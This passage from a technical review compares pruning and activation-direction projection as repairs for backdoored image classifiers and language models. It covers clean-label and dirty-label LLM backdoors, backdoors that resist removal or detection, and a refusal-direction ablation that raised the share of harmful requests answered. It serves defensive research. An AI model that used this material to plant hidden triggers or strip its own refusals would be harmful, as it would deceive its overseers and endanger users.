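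Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects the correct direction. In the small network, the faithful direction is neuron 3 alone, (0, 0, 1). Its component along the output weights (0, 2, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that an intervention using only this component has 20% of the original effect. The test would therefore classify neuron 3 as illusory.

This result depends on leaving the component at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe intervening on the subspace that the component spans, which requires rescaling the component to length one, and the intervention then has its full effect. But rescaling the component of the illusory direction v also gives the full effect, because that component lies along (0, 2, 1) too. The small network has only one output, so the test can't distinguish the two directions and doesn't settle the argument.

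Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is more practical. The 46.7% reduction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. The measure behind the 46.7% figure would also count lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure in the original paper. They argued that several components often contribute to an answer, so one that consistently shifts the preference by half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

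Wu and colleagues expect MLPs to contain many directions whose effect depends on an unused part. They would treat well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure in the network, whereas Makelov and colleagues think it more likely that the MLP plays no real role in the task. Makelov and colleagues' caution seems right for locating a backdoor, because a direction that works equally well with random weights is weak evidence of where training put the trigger. That caution matters less for repair, which aims to change how the model works.

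Most of the backdoor projections described earlier have some protection against this error. Karayalçin et al. and Kim et al. started from mean trigger differences, instead of searching for any direction that changes the output, and edited what the layers write to the residual stream. If the trigger only adds multiples of one vector, projecting out that vector leaves no trigger signal to take an unusual route.

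Mean differences are not fully reliable when the trigger's effect varies. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a constructed network with two kinds of input in each of two classes. Adding the mean difference between the classes moves both kinds of class B input into class A. For one kind, the whole effect comes from a hidden neuron that is inactive on every natural input of either class. In an extended version, the altered activations produce the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others.

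Grant and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range, and testing it in varied contexts. In the three-neuron network, the first check is enough to identify v as the false direction. Projecting out the true trigger direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 0), the clean activation, but projecting out v leaves neuron 2 at −0.5, a value that no natural input produces.

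## Why pruning and projection disagree about the same network

A repair works if the attack almost never succeeds afterwards and the model keeps its ordinary abilities. Pruning and projection can each work or fail on the same network, so there are four possible combinations of results. The location of the backdoor can explain each combination, but so can a poor choice of neurons, direction or layer.

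| Pruning | Projection | What it may mean about the backdoor | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | The trigger moves many neurons along one direction | Pruning deleted the wrong neurons, or had less information about the trigger |
| Works | Fails | A few neurons carry the trigger, but different ones on different inputs | The mean difference missed the shift, the layer was wrong, or the projection damaged the model |
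| Works | Works | A few neurons carry the trigger and change together | Both repairs blocked the attacker's output but left the trigger's signal in place |
| Fails | Fails | The trigger is spread over many neurons and many directions | The ranking and the direction were both poor, or the backdoor shares both with ordinary features |

### Pruning fails and projection works

This combination suggests a dense direction, as in the earlier repair example with 100 neurons. But direction studies usually use more information than pruning defences. Fine-Pruning, ANP and RNP use only clean data, and CLP uses no data at all, while Karayalçin et al., Ahlers et al. and Kim et al. all computed their directions from inputs that contained the real trigger. Pruning may therefore fail only because the defender had to guess which neurons to delete.

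Pruning works much better when the defender knows the trigger, as Xu and Koffas showed by deleting channels in order of TAC. Projection also gets worse with less information, as Ahlers and colleagues found when they estimated the shift without clean copies of the triggered images. Much of projection's apparent advantage could therefore come from knowing the trigger.

Whether pruning removes a backdoor also depends on the pruning method, as the Blended results showed, and no method is always better. In Iwahana and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a BadNets backdoor still worked 100% of the time after Fine-Pruning, but only 2.7% of the time after ANP. The results were reversed for a Trojan backdoor, which worked 2.1% of the time after Fine-Pruning and 100% of the time after ANP.

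No published study seems to have applied both pruning and projection to the neurons of one network with the same knowledge of the trigger. Fu and Gao's comparison on language-model adapters comes closest, but those adapters have only eight channels per module, too few to show much difference between the two methods.

### Pruning works and projection fails

Suppose the trigger raises one of five neurons by 5, a different one for each fifth of the inputs, and the backdoor fires if any of the five rises by 3 or more. Pruning all five neurons stops the backdoor. The mean trigger difference is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and projecting out that direction changes a shift of (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) into (4, −1, −1, −1, −1). One neuron still rises by 4, so the backdoor still fires.

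Shifts can also cancel in the mean. If the trigger raises a neuron's activation by 5 on half the inputs and lowers it by 5 on the other half, the mean difference is zero. A later layer that responds to large changes of either sign could still detect the trigger, and deleting the neuron would prevent this. Projection based on the mean difference would have no direction to remove, even though every shift lies along the same axis.

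The choice of layer can also make pruning and projection disagree. Ahlers and colleagues found that an input-aware trigger may become a stable shift only near the end of a convolutional network, so subtracting the mean in an earlier layer does little. A pruning method such as CLP doesn't require this choice because it scores neurons in every layer.

Pruning is itself a projection along neuron axes, so whenever pruning stops a backdoor, at least one projection does too. If pruning works and another projection fails, the researcher has removed the wrong directions, too few of them, or the right ones at the wrong layer.

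### When the two verdicts agree

If both repairs work, the simplest explanation is that the trigger moves a few neurons together, because its direction then lies close to those neurons' axes. A backdoor spread over many neurons can give the same result if the clean task doesn't need those neurons. Both repairs may also have only stopped the network from choosing the target class, as possibly happened with the edited TrojanNN network.

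A network may also still have a backdoor that other inputs can activate, even when the known trigger rarely works. Abad and colleagues repaired image classifiers with BAN, a defence that fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%. They then searched for changes to each image that would move its activations along the trigger direction and make the network choose the target class. The altered images succeeded 74% to 87% of the time.

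This is weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than it seems. The search could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its range, which may be enough to fool an ordinary classifier. Before the repair, a search with the same limit that ignored the trigger direction succeeded at least 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. A fair test would be to run the same search on a network that never had a backdoor and compare the results.

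If both pruning and projection fail to remove the backdoor, it may be spread across many neurons and directions. But a poor neuron ranking combined with a poorly estimated direction could produce the same result, as could a backdoor that shares its neurons and directions with ordinary features.

### Fourteen attacks and twelve defences

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests 14 attacks on image classifiers against 12 defences. It uses two scores, orthogonality and linearity, to explain why each defence fails on some attacks.

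The orthogonality score is the angle between two gradients. They take a batch of 1,024 clean images and a batch of triggered ones, and compute the average gradient of the loss over all the network's weights for each. With g_c for the clean gradient and g_b for the backdoor gradient, the score is

arccos( g_b·g_c / (‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖) ).

They treat angles of about 70 degrees or more as orthogonal. The motivation for orthogonality is that networks learn the backdoor before they finish learning the clean task. A BadNets backdoor already worked every time after ten passes through the data, when clean accuracy was only 71%. If later training changes the weights by Δθ, the output on a triggered image x changes by about ∇f(x)·Δθ, which is zero when the gradient and the weight change are perpendicular. The network can then keep improving on clean images without losing the backdoor.

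Zhang and colleagues also expect pruning to work best on highly orthogonal attacks, because the backdoor should then be easier to separate from the ordinary classifier. Orthogonality alone doesn't support this expectation, because it doesn't show that the backdoor has its own neurons. Two tasks can have perpendicular gradients and still depend on all the same weights, just as the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular although each is nonzero in both coordinates.

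The linearity score is computed on the neurons involved in the backdoor, which are selected using Shapley values, a measure of each neuron's contribution. Random noise is added to the inputs of this smaller network, and a linear regression is fitted from the changes in each layer's input to the changes in its output. The score is R², the share of the output changes that the regression explains. It measures how linearly the layers respond, not how many directions the trigger uses, so a purely linear layer that carried the trigger's effect along 100 directions would still score 1.

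The table compares two pruning defences with three filters on CIFAR-10. For pruning, the numbers are attack success rates after pruning (lower is better). For the filters, they are the percentages of poisoned images detected (higher is better).

| Attack | Orthogonality | Linearity | Fine-Pruning | ANP | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 0.99 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
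| Dynamic | 74° | 0.99 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Lira | 73° | 1.00 | 60.4 | 21.7 | 98 | 0 | 80 |
| SIG | 72° | 0.77 | 79.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| DFST | 64° | 0.79 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 99.9 | 94.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Composite | 43° | 0.68 | 91.3 | 94.9 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Dynamic uses patches, Lira adds faint noise, SIG blends in a fence-like pattern, and DFST applies an image filter. Reflection blends a second picture into the image, and Composite's trigger is a combination of ordinary image features. Activation clustering divides each class's activations into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect. SPECTRE resembles spectral signatures but first rescales the activations so that a weak signal from the poisoned images stands out.

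The scores fit the extreme cases well. BadNets scores high on both and is easy to defend against, while Composite scores low on both and defeats most of the defences. The scores explain much less about the attacks between these extremes. SIG and Lira are more orthogonal than DFST, but Fine-Pruning nearly eliminates DFST and leaves the other two mostly working. Across the 13 attacks with an orthogonality score, the rank correlation between that score and the success rate after Fine-Pruning is about −0.17.

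A more controlled experiment supports orthogonality better. Zhang and colleagues kept the same patch trigger but trained the network to respond to it only on images of one class, so the backdoor also had to recognise the class. The angle fell from about 79 degrees to between 47 and 50. After Fine-Pruning, the backdoor still succeeded 7%, 50% and 9% of the time for three choices of class, compared with 1% for the ordinary patch. Linearity stayed at 0.95 or higher, so it can't explain the difference. This suggests backdoors are harder to prune when they depend on ordinary features, even if the trigger stays the same.

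### A filter is not a projection

The filters and the pruning defences often disagree. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, the DFST backdoor still worked 65% of the time after Fine-Pruning and 69% after ANP, but all three filters found every poisoned image. This backdoor looks like a dense direction that pruning cannot remove. The reverse happened with the Dynamic backdoor on CIFAR-10, where both pruning defences worked but activation clustering found nothing.

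Filtering and pruning do different jobs. A filter cleans the training set for a new network, and succeeds if the activations of poisoned images are separable from those of clean images with the same label. Pruning deletes neurons from a network that already has the backdoor, and succeeds only if the rest of the network works without them. Poisoned images could be easy to separate because of a dense direction or a single neuron or, in a dirty-label attack, partly because they come from other classes.

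The detection rates on GTSRB also call for some caution. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE flagged about 30% of the clean images there, whether or not the training set contained poison. Their detection rates were always 67%, 83% or 100%, which suggests that each test included very few poisoned images, perhaps six.

Reflection on CIFAR-10 defeated all five of these defences, so it is a reasonable candidate for a spread-out backdoor. But none of these defences projects out a trigger direction, and the filters may have failed because the poisoned images looked too much like the target class. Fine-Pruning nearly removed the BadNets backdoor here but not in the tests by Xu and Koffas or by Iwahana and colleagues, so even that result may not hold elsewhere.

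### Dirty-label and clean-label backdoors in language models

In language models, whether a defence works can depend on how the attacker labels the poisoned examples. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B using three kinds of trigger: a rare token, a natural phrase and a sentence style. The defences BEEAR and CRoW reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6%, but clean-label attacks still worked about 90% of the time. With RepGuard, the average success rate was 30.6% for clean-label attacks and 91.7% for dirty-label attacks. With DeCE, it was about 60% for both.

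None of these is a plain pruning or projection method, but the result matters here because the same model and trigger can lead to opposite conclusions depending on how the attacker labelled the poisoned data. To look for the reason, Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to measure each feature in a clean model and a poisoned model, both with and without the trigger.

This design includes the clean-model comparison that many direction studies lack. For three dirty-label attacks on Gemma-2-9B, adding the trigger to a clean model barely changed its preference for the attacker's label over the correct one. The poisoned weights also had little effect on inputs without the trigger. At least 86.6% of the total change in preference appeared only when both were present.

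For each attack, they then took the 60 features that contributed most to this change and sorted them into four types. For each type, the table shows the average activations of one example feature and the number of features among the 180 from dirty-label attacks and the 180 from clean-label attacks.

| Feature type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Dirty-label count | Clean-label count |
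|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 91 | 38 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 42 | 33 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 32 | 74 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 15 | 35 |

An interaction feature becomes active only when a poisoned model receives the trigger, so removing it should do little harm to ordinary behaviour. A suppressed feature is normally active but switches off when the backdoor fires. Mixed features are already active on ordinary inputs, and weight-modified features are stronger in the poisoned model even without the trigger. Interaction features made up half of the features for dirty-label attacks and about a fifth for clean-label attacks. Mixed features were the most common type for clean-label attacks.

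Zeng and colleagues conclude that BEEAR and CRoW work when the backdoor has separate components and fail when it relies on features with ordinary uses. This is plausible because, in a clean-label attack, the trigger appears in correctly labelled examples of the target class, alongside the class's ordinary features. However, their sorting rule also labels as "mixed" any feature that doesn't fit the other three types. A feature counts as an interaction feature only if its activation with the trigger in the poisoned model is more than twice its activation in any other condition, plus a small margin. The activation of the mixed example in the table about doubles, so a somewhat stronger response would have made it an interaction feature.

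Clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, also resist pruning. In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), deleting the least active neurons left the attack success rate unchanged in several settings. The largest drop was 28 percentage points, with a standard error of 27. *Temporal Poisoning* attributes this to neurons that process both the trigger and ordinary inputs. But the test used only the pruning stage of Fine-Pruning, on one layer, and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by four points, so ranking neurons poorly could also explain the failure. Clean-label backdoors aren't always hard to prune. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang and colleagues, Fine-Pruning reduced the success rate of a clean-label attack from 98.5% to 3.7%.

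The SAE results do not show whether either kind of backdoor has a dense direction, because the number of interaction features depends on how many of the backdoor's directions have no ordinary use, not on how many neurons each direction involves. A backdoor could consist of one interaction feature spread over the whole residual stream, or of several mixed features that each involve only a few neurons. Pruning and projection are both harder when the backdoor shares directions with ordinary features.

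To test whether the features matter, Zeng and colleagues reset suspicious ones to their values in a reference model without a backdoor. On Llama, this brought the average attack success rate below 10% for both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. One method can therefore work on both kinds, which weakens their claim that the split between defences is structural. The experiment also doesn't directly confirm the four types, because they chose features by how unusual the activations were, not by type. They reported the lowest success rate they could reach without much loss of accuracy. A real defender couldn't measure the success rate and would have to choose the settings without it.

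### Faults in the projection itself

Projection can fail even with a well-chosen direction if ordinary activations have a large average along it. Suppose ordinary activations lie at (10, 0) and some behaviour shifts them by (3, 4), a distance of 5. The direction of the shift is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out this direction moves an ordinary activation from (10, 0) to (6.4, −4.8), a distance of 6, which is more than the behaviour shifted it.

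In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that this happens in the last layer of several language models, though they studied refusal of harmful requests, not backdoors. They proved that projection in this layer adds a fixed pattern to the scores of all possible next tokens, multiplied by the cosine between the activation vector and the direction. It also rescales all the scores together, which doesn't change which token scores highest. Activations in this layer have a large mean, so removing a direction that overlaps with the mean affects ordinary text too.

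In Llama-3.2-3B, the activations' average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.32 on harmful requests and −0.28 on ordinary ones, so the projection was nearly as strong on ordinary requests, which it should have left alone. After the projection removed the refusal direction, the model still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the projection made half of the outputs collapse into repetition.

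Dang and Ngo fix this by making the direction perpendicular to the mean of ordinary activations. In the example above, the direction becomes (0, 1), and ordinary activations stay at (10, 0). The behaviour's activations move from (13, 4) to (13, 0), so the part of the shift along the mean remains. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 10% to 57%, and in Gemma-2-9B, the share of collapsed outputs fell from 50% to 1%.

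Another option is to keep the direction and reset the component along it to its ordinary average, as Ahlers and colleagues did for image triggers. In the example, this moves (13, 4) back to (10, 0). But it also moves an ordinary activation at (12, 0), because its component is larger than average. Across the eight models that Dang and Ngo tested, this version sometimes removed refusal more effectively, but on the three with the largest overlaps, the share of ordinary answers it changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher.

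The same fault might affect some backdoor projections. Kim and colleagues make the backdoor direction perpendicular to the ordinary mean at each layer, which is nearly the same correction. Karayalçin and colleagues do not, but their vision transformers lost little clean accuracy, which suggests that the overlap was rarely serious. Dang and Ngo's exact result applies only to the last layer, because later layers can change the effect of an earlier projection. They also found that the direction best at separating harmful from ordinary prompts was the worst one to remove, so an accurate probe may give a poor direction for repair.

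Collapsed outputs also make success rates unreliable. In Dang and Ngo's tests, one standard automatic judge labelled 1.7% of the collapsed text harmful, and another labelled 98.3% of it harmful.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) report that projection caused much more damage than a neuron-based edit when they tried to make Llama-3.2-3B unable to recognise one of four news topics at a time. Projection reduced accuracy on the chosen topic from 100% to zero, but also reduced accuracy on the other topics by 92 to 100 percentage points. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from about 7 to more than 900.

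Haider and colleagues' own method changes a neuron only when its activation is within the range typical of the chosen topic, by default within 2.5 standard deviations of the topic's average. Accuracy fell by 89 to 98 points on the chosen topic but by only 19 to 39 points on the others, and perplexity rose by less than 1. Projection did remove the topic here, but it ruined the model, so it failed as a repair. Dang and Ngo's common mean could explain the damage, although Haider and colleagues did not test for it.

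The advantage seems to come more from the range limit than from the use of neurons. When Haider and colleagues set 30% of the layer's neurons to zero regardless of their activations, accuracy on the other topics fell by 53 to 80 points. Steering, which moves activations along a direction, also did less damage with the range limit, raising perplexity by 0.9 to 1.8 instead of 2.2 to 5.7.

Range limits might therefore help with backdoors that share neurons or directions with ordinary features. In the poisoned model, the mixed feature in the table above had an average activation of about 28 without the trigger and 53 with it. An edit that changed only unusually high activations could weaken the backdoor without affecting most ordinary uses of the feature.

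## How to tell a dense direction from a backdoor that is truly spread out

A backdoor can only be called spread out at a particular layer, because a trigger can shift activations in many unrelated directions at one layer and in a single direction a few layers later. Near the output, removing a handful of directions is almost always enough to stop the attack, even if the backdoor was spread out in earlier layers.

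### Why the last layer proves little

An image classifier with C classes usually ends in a linear layer, which gives class k the score wₖ·a + bₖ. The network's answer depends only on the differences between scores:

(wₖ − wⱼ)·a + (bₖ − bⱼ).

With C classes, all the weight differences wₖ − wⱼ are linear combinations of just C − 1 of them. A ten-class model's prediction therefore depends on at most nine directions in the last hidden layer, even if that layer has 512 neurons. Projecting out all nine leaves only the biases to determine the prediction, so the model predicts the same class for every image, with or without the trigger.

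If the backdoor has a single target class t, projecting out one direction is usually enough to disable it. Let w̄ be the average weight vector of the other classes. Projecting out wₜ − w̄ makes the target's score equal to the average of the other scores, apart from a constant from the biases. An average cannot exceed the largest score in it, so the network never chooses the target class unless that class has an unusually large bias. The attack success rate falls to zero however the network detected the trigger, but the network also misclassifies every genuine image of the target class. So a one-direction repair at this layer is not evidence that the backdoor was low-rank in earlier layers.

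The same problem affects Abad and colleagues' argument that many different pixel triggers lead to one "backdoor region" in activation space. They compare a backdoored network to a hash function, which can map different inputs to the same output. But they define the region as all the activations that the rest of the network assigns to the target class. A clean network also has such a region for every class, and it contains the activations of genuine pictures of that class.

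A language model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the limit of C − 1 directions doesn't restrict anything. But a planted response usually starts with a particular token, and removing the direction that raises that token's score could stop the attack in the same way.

Ahlers and colleagues expect trigger differences to line up in at least one layer, early for simple patterns and deeper for more structured ones. Requiring only one layer makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because the differences nearly always line up in the last layers. Suppose a trigger shifts each input's activations along one of 100 perpendicular directions, and the next block of layers has a detector for each shift but passes on only the sum of the detectors' outputs. The stable rank of the trigger differences is 100 before the block and 1 after it. Both numbers are correct,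 but only the first describes how the network represented the trigger when the block detected it.

### A test on one network

To distinguish the three cases, a researcher needs a network with a known trigger and two sets of inputs. The first set provides the matrix of trigger differences at a chosen layer, and the second is only for measuring the results. The researcher then plots the attack success rate against

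- the number of neurons removed, in order of trigger-activated change (TAC);
- the number of directions removed, starting with the top singular vector of the uncentred matrix;
- the number of neurons removed after a random rotation of the layer's axes, with TAC recomputed for the new axes;
- the number of random directions removed.

Every edit should reset the removed component to its average on clean inputs, so that no method gains from a better replacement value. Both rankings are based on how much the trigger changes the activations, so both can favor large changes that may not affect the output.

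Rotating the activations tests whether the neuron axes matter. To prune in rotated axes, the researcher rotates the activations, resets the chosen coordinates, and rotates back, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the backdoor sits in a few neurons, it looks dense in the rotated axes, and pruning should get much harder. The rotation should make little difference if the backdoor has no special relation to the neurons.

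Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, the trigger shifts each input's activations by a length of 10, and the backdoor fires as long as more than half of that length remains. The table shows how many removals are needed to stop the backdoor.

| How the trigger acts | Neurons | Neurons after rotation | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moves four neurons by 5 each | 3 | about 27 | 1 |
| It moves all 100 neurons by 1 each | 75 | about 27 | 1 |
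| It moves each input in its own random direction | about 75 | about 75 | about 75 |

Removing random directions takes about 75 steps in every row because each step removes about 1% of the shift's energy. If the backdoor is in a few neurons, the neuron and direction curves should both drop early, and the rotated curve later. If those neurons respond to different inputs, both curves still drop early, but the direction curve drops no faster than the neuron curve. If the backdoor is a dense direction, the direction curve drops almost at once and the neuron curve much later. If the backdoor is truly spread out, all the curves fall slowly, and removing the chosen directions works no better than removing random ones.

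The second row is the worst case for pruning because the shift is perfectly even across neurons. A dense direction with normally distributed weights would need about 27 neurons with or without the rotation.

**Held-out inputs.** In the last row, suppose the researcher computes the directions from only 50 inputs. Removing all 50 directions eliminates the whole shift on those inputs, so the backdoor seems to have at most 50 dimensions. On new inputs, the same edit removes only half the shift's energy, which leaves about 71% of its length, and the backdoor still fires. Fu and Gao measured the drop from 60.4% to zero on the same 12 instructions they used to compute their directions. But the success rate also fell from 70.3% to zero on 50 unseen instructions, so their result doesn't have this problem.

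A random edit is a useful comparison only if it changes the model about as much as the real one. Fu and Gao also projected out random directions, and the attack then succeeded 72.9% of the time. But on average a random direction removed less than 1% of what the adapter writes, because an adapter with eight channels can write to only eight of a module's 896 output dimensions. Pruning two random channels was a fairer control, and it cut the success rate to 5.4%, compared with zero when the two channels most sensitive to the trigger were pruned. Most of pruning's effect therefore came from removing a quarter of the adapter, regardless of which quarter it was.

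The researcher should repeat the curves at each layer, again with edits of comparable size. When Fu and Gao projected out the trigger directions only in MLP modules, the attack stopped completely, but when they did so only in attention modules, it still succeeded 46.2% of the time. The MLP edit was also larger, changing the adapter's weights by 54.6% compared with 21.5% for the attention edit, so the difference may not mean that the backdoor is in the MLPs. When they weakened the MLP edit to the size of the attention edit, the attack succeeded 30.4% of the time. An edit of that size worked best in the last eight of the model's 24 layers, where it left the success rate at 12.5%. In the first eight layers, it raised the rate to 70.8%.

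**Clean performance.** The researcher should also measure clean performance at each point on a curve, including accuracy on genuine images of the target class. For a language model, the tests should include refusal of harmful requests, because Kim and colleagues found that deleting a backdoor direction can weaken it. They should also measure how often the model gives the attacker's response without the trigger. In Fu and Gao's partial edits of early and middle layers, that rate rose from 8.3% to as much as 66.7%.

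The last step is to retrain the edited network briefly on a few poisoned examples, because suppressed backdoors can return quickly, and to train a network that never had the backdoor on the same examples for comparison. If the edited network learns the behaviour faster, the removed neurons or directions were necessary for the attack but did not contain everything the network had learned about it.

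### Input-dependent triggers

A trigger that differs for every image seems the most likely to need many directions. In Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, a pattern made for one image should not work on another, so the network has to detect whether the pattern matches the image. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) points out that this is true of sample-specific backdoors in general.

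The only evidence of spread comes from the subtraction experiments on convolutional networks, where one average shift failed in the early layers but worked much better after the last block. The early failure shows that the shifts vary between images, but they could vary within three dimensions or three hundred. The late success has the last-layer problem. Karayalçin and colleagues steered a vision transformer with this trigger, but their CIFAR-100 table of weight-orthogonalization results by attack omits the trigger. So the rank in the middle layers is unknown. The one-direction estimate is clearly poor there, but that isn't evidence of high rank.

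There is good evidence that SSBA, whose faint pattern also differs from image to image, is low rank. When Karayalçin and colleagues removed one direction in the Tiny ImageNet transformer with 10% poisoning, the attack's success rate fell from 99.3% to 0.1%. The network still recognised 90% of genuine target-class images, down from 94%.

This network assigned 2,224 of the 3,200 images altered in the adversarial search to the target class. At layer 6 of 12, the activation shifts for those 2,224 images had an average cosine of 0.81 with the trigger direction, compared with 0.25 for the rest. So by the middle of the network, different patterns were producing nearly the same signal.

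### Overlays that cover the whole image

If the overlay in the Blended attack is a picture τ, an image x becomes (1 − α)x + ατ for some small α. The trigger difference in the pixels is therefore

α(τ − x).

The first part is the same for every image. The second is a faded negative of the image, so even with this simple trigger, the difference at the input varies from image to image.

Karayalçin and colleagues argue that a vision transformer has to look for different features of the overlay in different patches, and that its early layers have not yet combined them. Whether this counts as spread out depends on the space in which we count directions. If the trigger adds a fixed but different vector to each patch, it moves the concatenated vector of all patches in one direction, but in the space of a single patch's activations it may use as many directions as there are patches. A researcher should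 report which space the count refers to.

This could explain why Blended on CIFAR-100 survived the one-direction edit about half the time, and it makes that network the best candidate among the image models for a backdoor with several directions. But a poor estimate of the direction could also explain the result. The team chose the direction by its effect in steering, and the best layer for steering may not give the best direction to remove from the whole network. Removing the second and third singular directions as well would help distinguish these explanations. If the attack then stopped working, the backdoor would use a few directions, which is still far from truly spread out.

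### Several triggers in one model

If ten triggers each have their own direction, and these directions are perpendicular, the pooled matrix can have a stable rank of up to 10 even if each trigger's matrix has a stable rank of 1. The model would then contain ten compact backdoors rather than one spread-out backdoor. The test should therefore measure stable rank for each trigger separately as well as for the pooled matrix.

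Triggers in the same model often shift activations in partly the same direction. In Fu and Gao's adapter with three triggers and three malicious responses, the cosines between the triggers' activation differences were 0.44 to 0.55. Three shifts of equal length with cosines of 0.5 have a stable rank of 1.5. When they computed the directions from only one of the three triggers, removing one direction per module still stopped all three. As with their polite phrases, this may be because the adapter amplifies one direction whatever the input, so the result is weak evidence about models without adapters.

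*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested how backdoors interact when training can change all the weights. The study used six language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors: switching to French or German, positive or negative sentiment, upper or lower case, and two fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three unusual words. To remove one backdoor, the team trained the model for 20 steps on text in which that trigger was followed by an ordinary continuation.

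Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also stopped the French one. Training on text without triggers did not, so ordinary forgetting does not explain this. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, whose language triggers were added during pre-training, removing either language trigger also removed the other. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, nearly always survived the removal of other kinds.

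To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal moved the activations of every attention head and MLP on triggered text. The closer a removal's profile of movements was to that of the backdoor's own removal, the less often the backdoor still worked, with rank correlations between about 0.70 and 0.95 across the six models.

This suggests that the backdoors share components, but it doesn't show that they share directions, because the profile records only how far each component's activation moved. Two removals could shift every head by the same amount in perpendicular directions and have identical profiles. The correlation is also partly unavoidable, because once a model stops answering in French, its activations will resemble those of a model trained not to answer in French.

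The triggers' similar form could also explain the sharing. Training a model to ignore one string of three rare words may teach it to ignore such strings in general. To test this, Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. This suggests that the sharing doesn't depend entirely on the triggers having a similar form, though they tested only one pair of backdoors.

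*Backdoor4Good* (2026), a benchmark of backdoors planted for useful purposes, reports that multiple backdoors in one model can dominate or suppress each other. It attributes this to shared representational resources, but triggers trained to produce incompatible answers would compete at the output even if they shared no earlier representations. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct way to look for common directions. The method selects sparse-autoencoder features that recur in at least two of three backdoors, then tests them on backdoors that were not used to select them. Since each feature has a direction, success on the new backdoors would be better evidence of shared directions than similar profiles are.

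### The model that resisted one-direction removal

Fu and Gao's evidence that the backdoor in Spark-X2.6-4B is spread over all eight channels comes from shrinking the adapter's output weights. With the weights at 70% of their original size, the exact trigger still worked 91.7% of the time. At 50% it worked 25% of the time, and at 30% it never worked.

A one-dimensional backdoor could produce the same curve. Suppose the trigger adds 10 along a single direction and the backdoor fires when the shift is at least 4. Shrinking the weights to 50% leaves a shift of 5, so the backdoor still fires, but shrinking them to 30% leaves a shift of 3, which is too small. The scaling test therefore measures how far the trigger's shift exceeds the threshold, not how many directions the backdoor uses.

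Another of their measurements suggests that the trigger differences in Spark have low rank. The differences had an average cosine consistency of 0.869, close to the 0.928 in the small Qwen model where the projection worked. If the differences have similar lengths, one direction captures at least about three quarters of their energy, whether the figure compares them with each other or with their mean. The stable rank would then be no more than about 1.3.

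The projection may have failed because it removed the wrong direction. Centring had already subtracted the shift that all the triggered inputs share, and in Spark the remaining variation may not have pointed along a direction that the backdoor needed. Or the projection may have removed the main direction, and the remaining quarter of the energy was enough to fire the backdoor. One could test this by removing the uncentred mean difference first, then further directions one at a time, and measuring the attack's success after each removal. Removing all eight directions must stop the attack because nothing of the adapter is left, so only the results for one to seven are informative.

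Like the previous case, their double-negation trigger does not establish high rank. It survived the removal of one direction but not of six, and they report no results in between, so removing two might have been enough. Removing six of the adapter's eight channels would probably stop many compact backdoors too.

### Looking for the direction in the weights

All of these tests need the trigger. Without it, a defender could try to find the direction in the weights. Karayalçin and colleagues compared each class's weight vector in the final layer of a vision transformer with the weights that early layers use to write to the residual stream. They added up the overlaps above a threshold for each class and flagged the network if one class's total was far higher than the others.

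This identified WaNet and BPP easily, often gave borderline results for SSBA, and did not clearly detect the TrojanNN patch. Early layers in the WaNet and BPP networks seem to write almost directly towards the target class, which may be why removing their trigger directions made the CIFAR-100 networks misclassify so many genuine target-class images.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves, under standard hardness assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can detect certain planted directions from the weights. If a defender without the trigger finds neither suspicious neurons nor a suspicious direction, the backdoor may therefore still be compact. Attackers can also design backdoors to resist pruning, so a backdoor that survives pruning doesn't show how ordinary training would have arranged the trigger.
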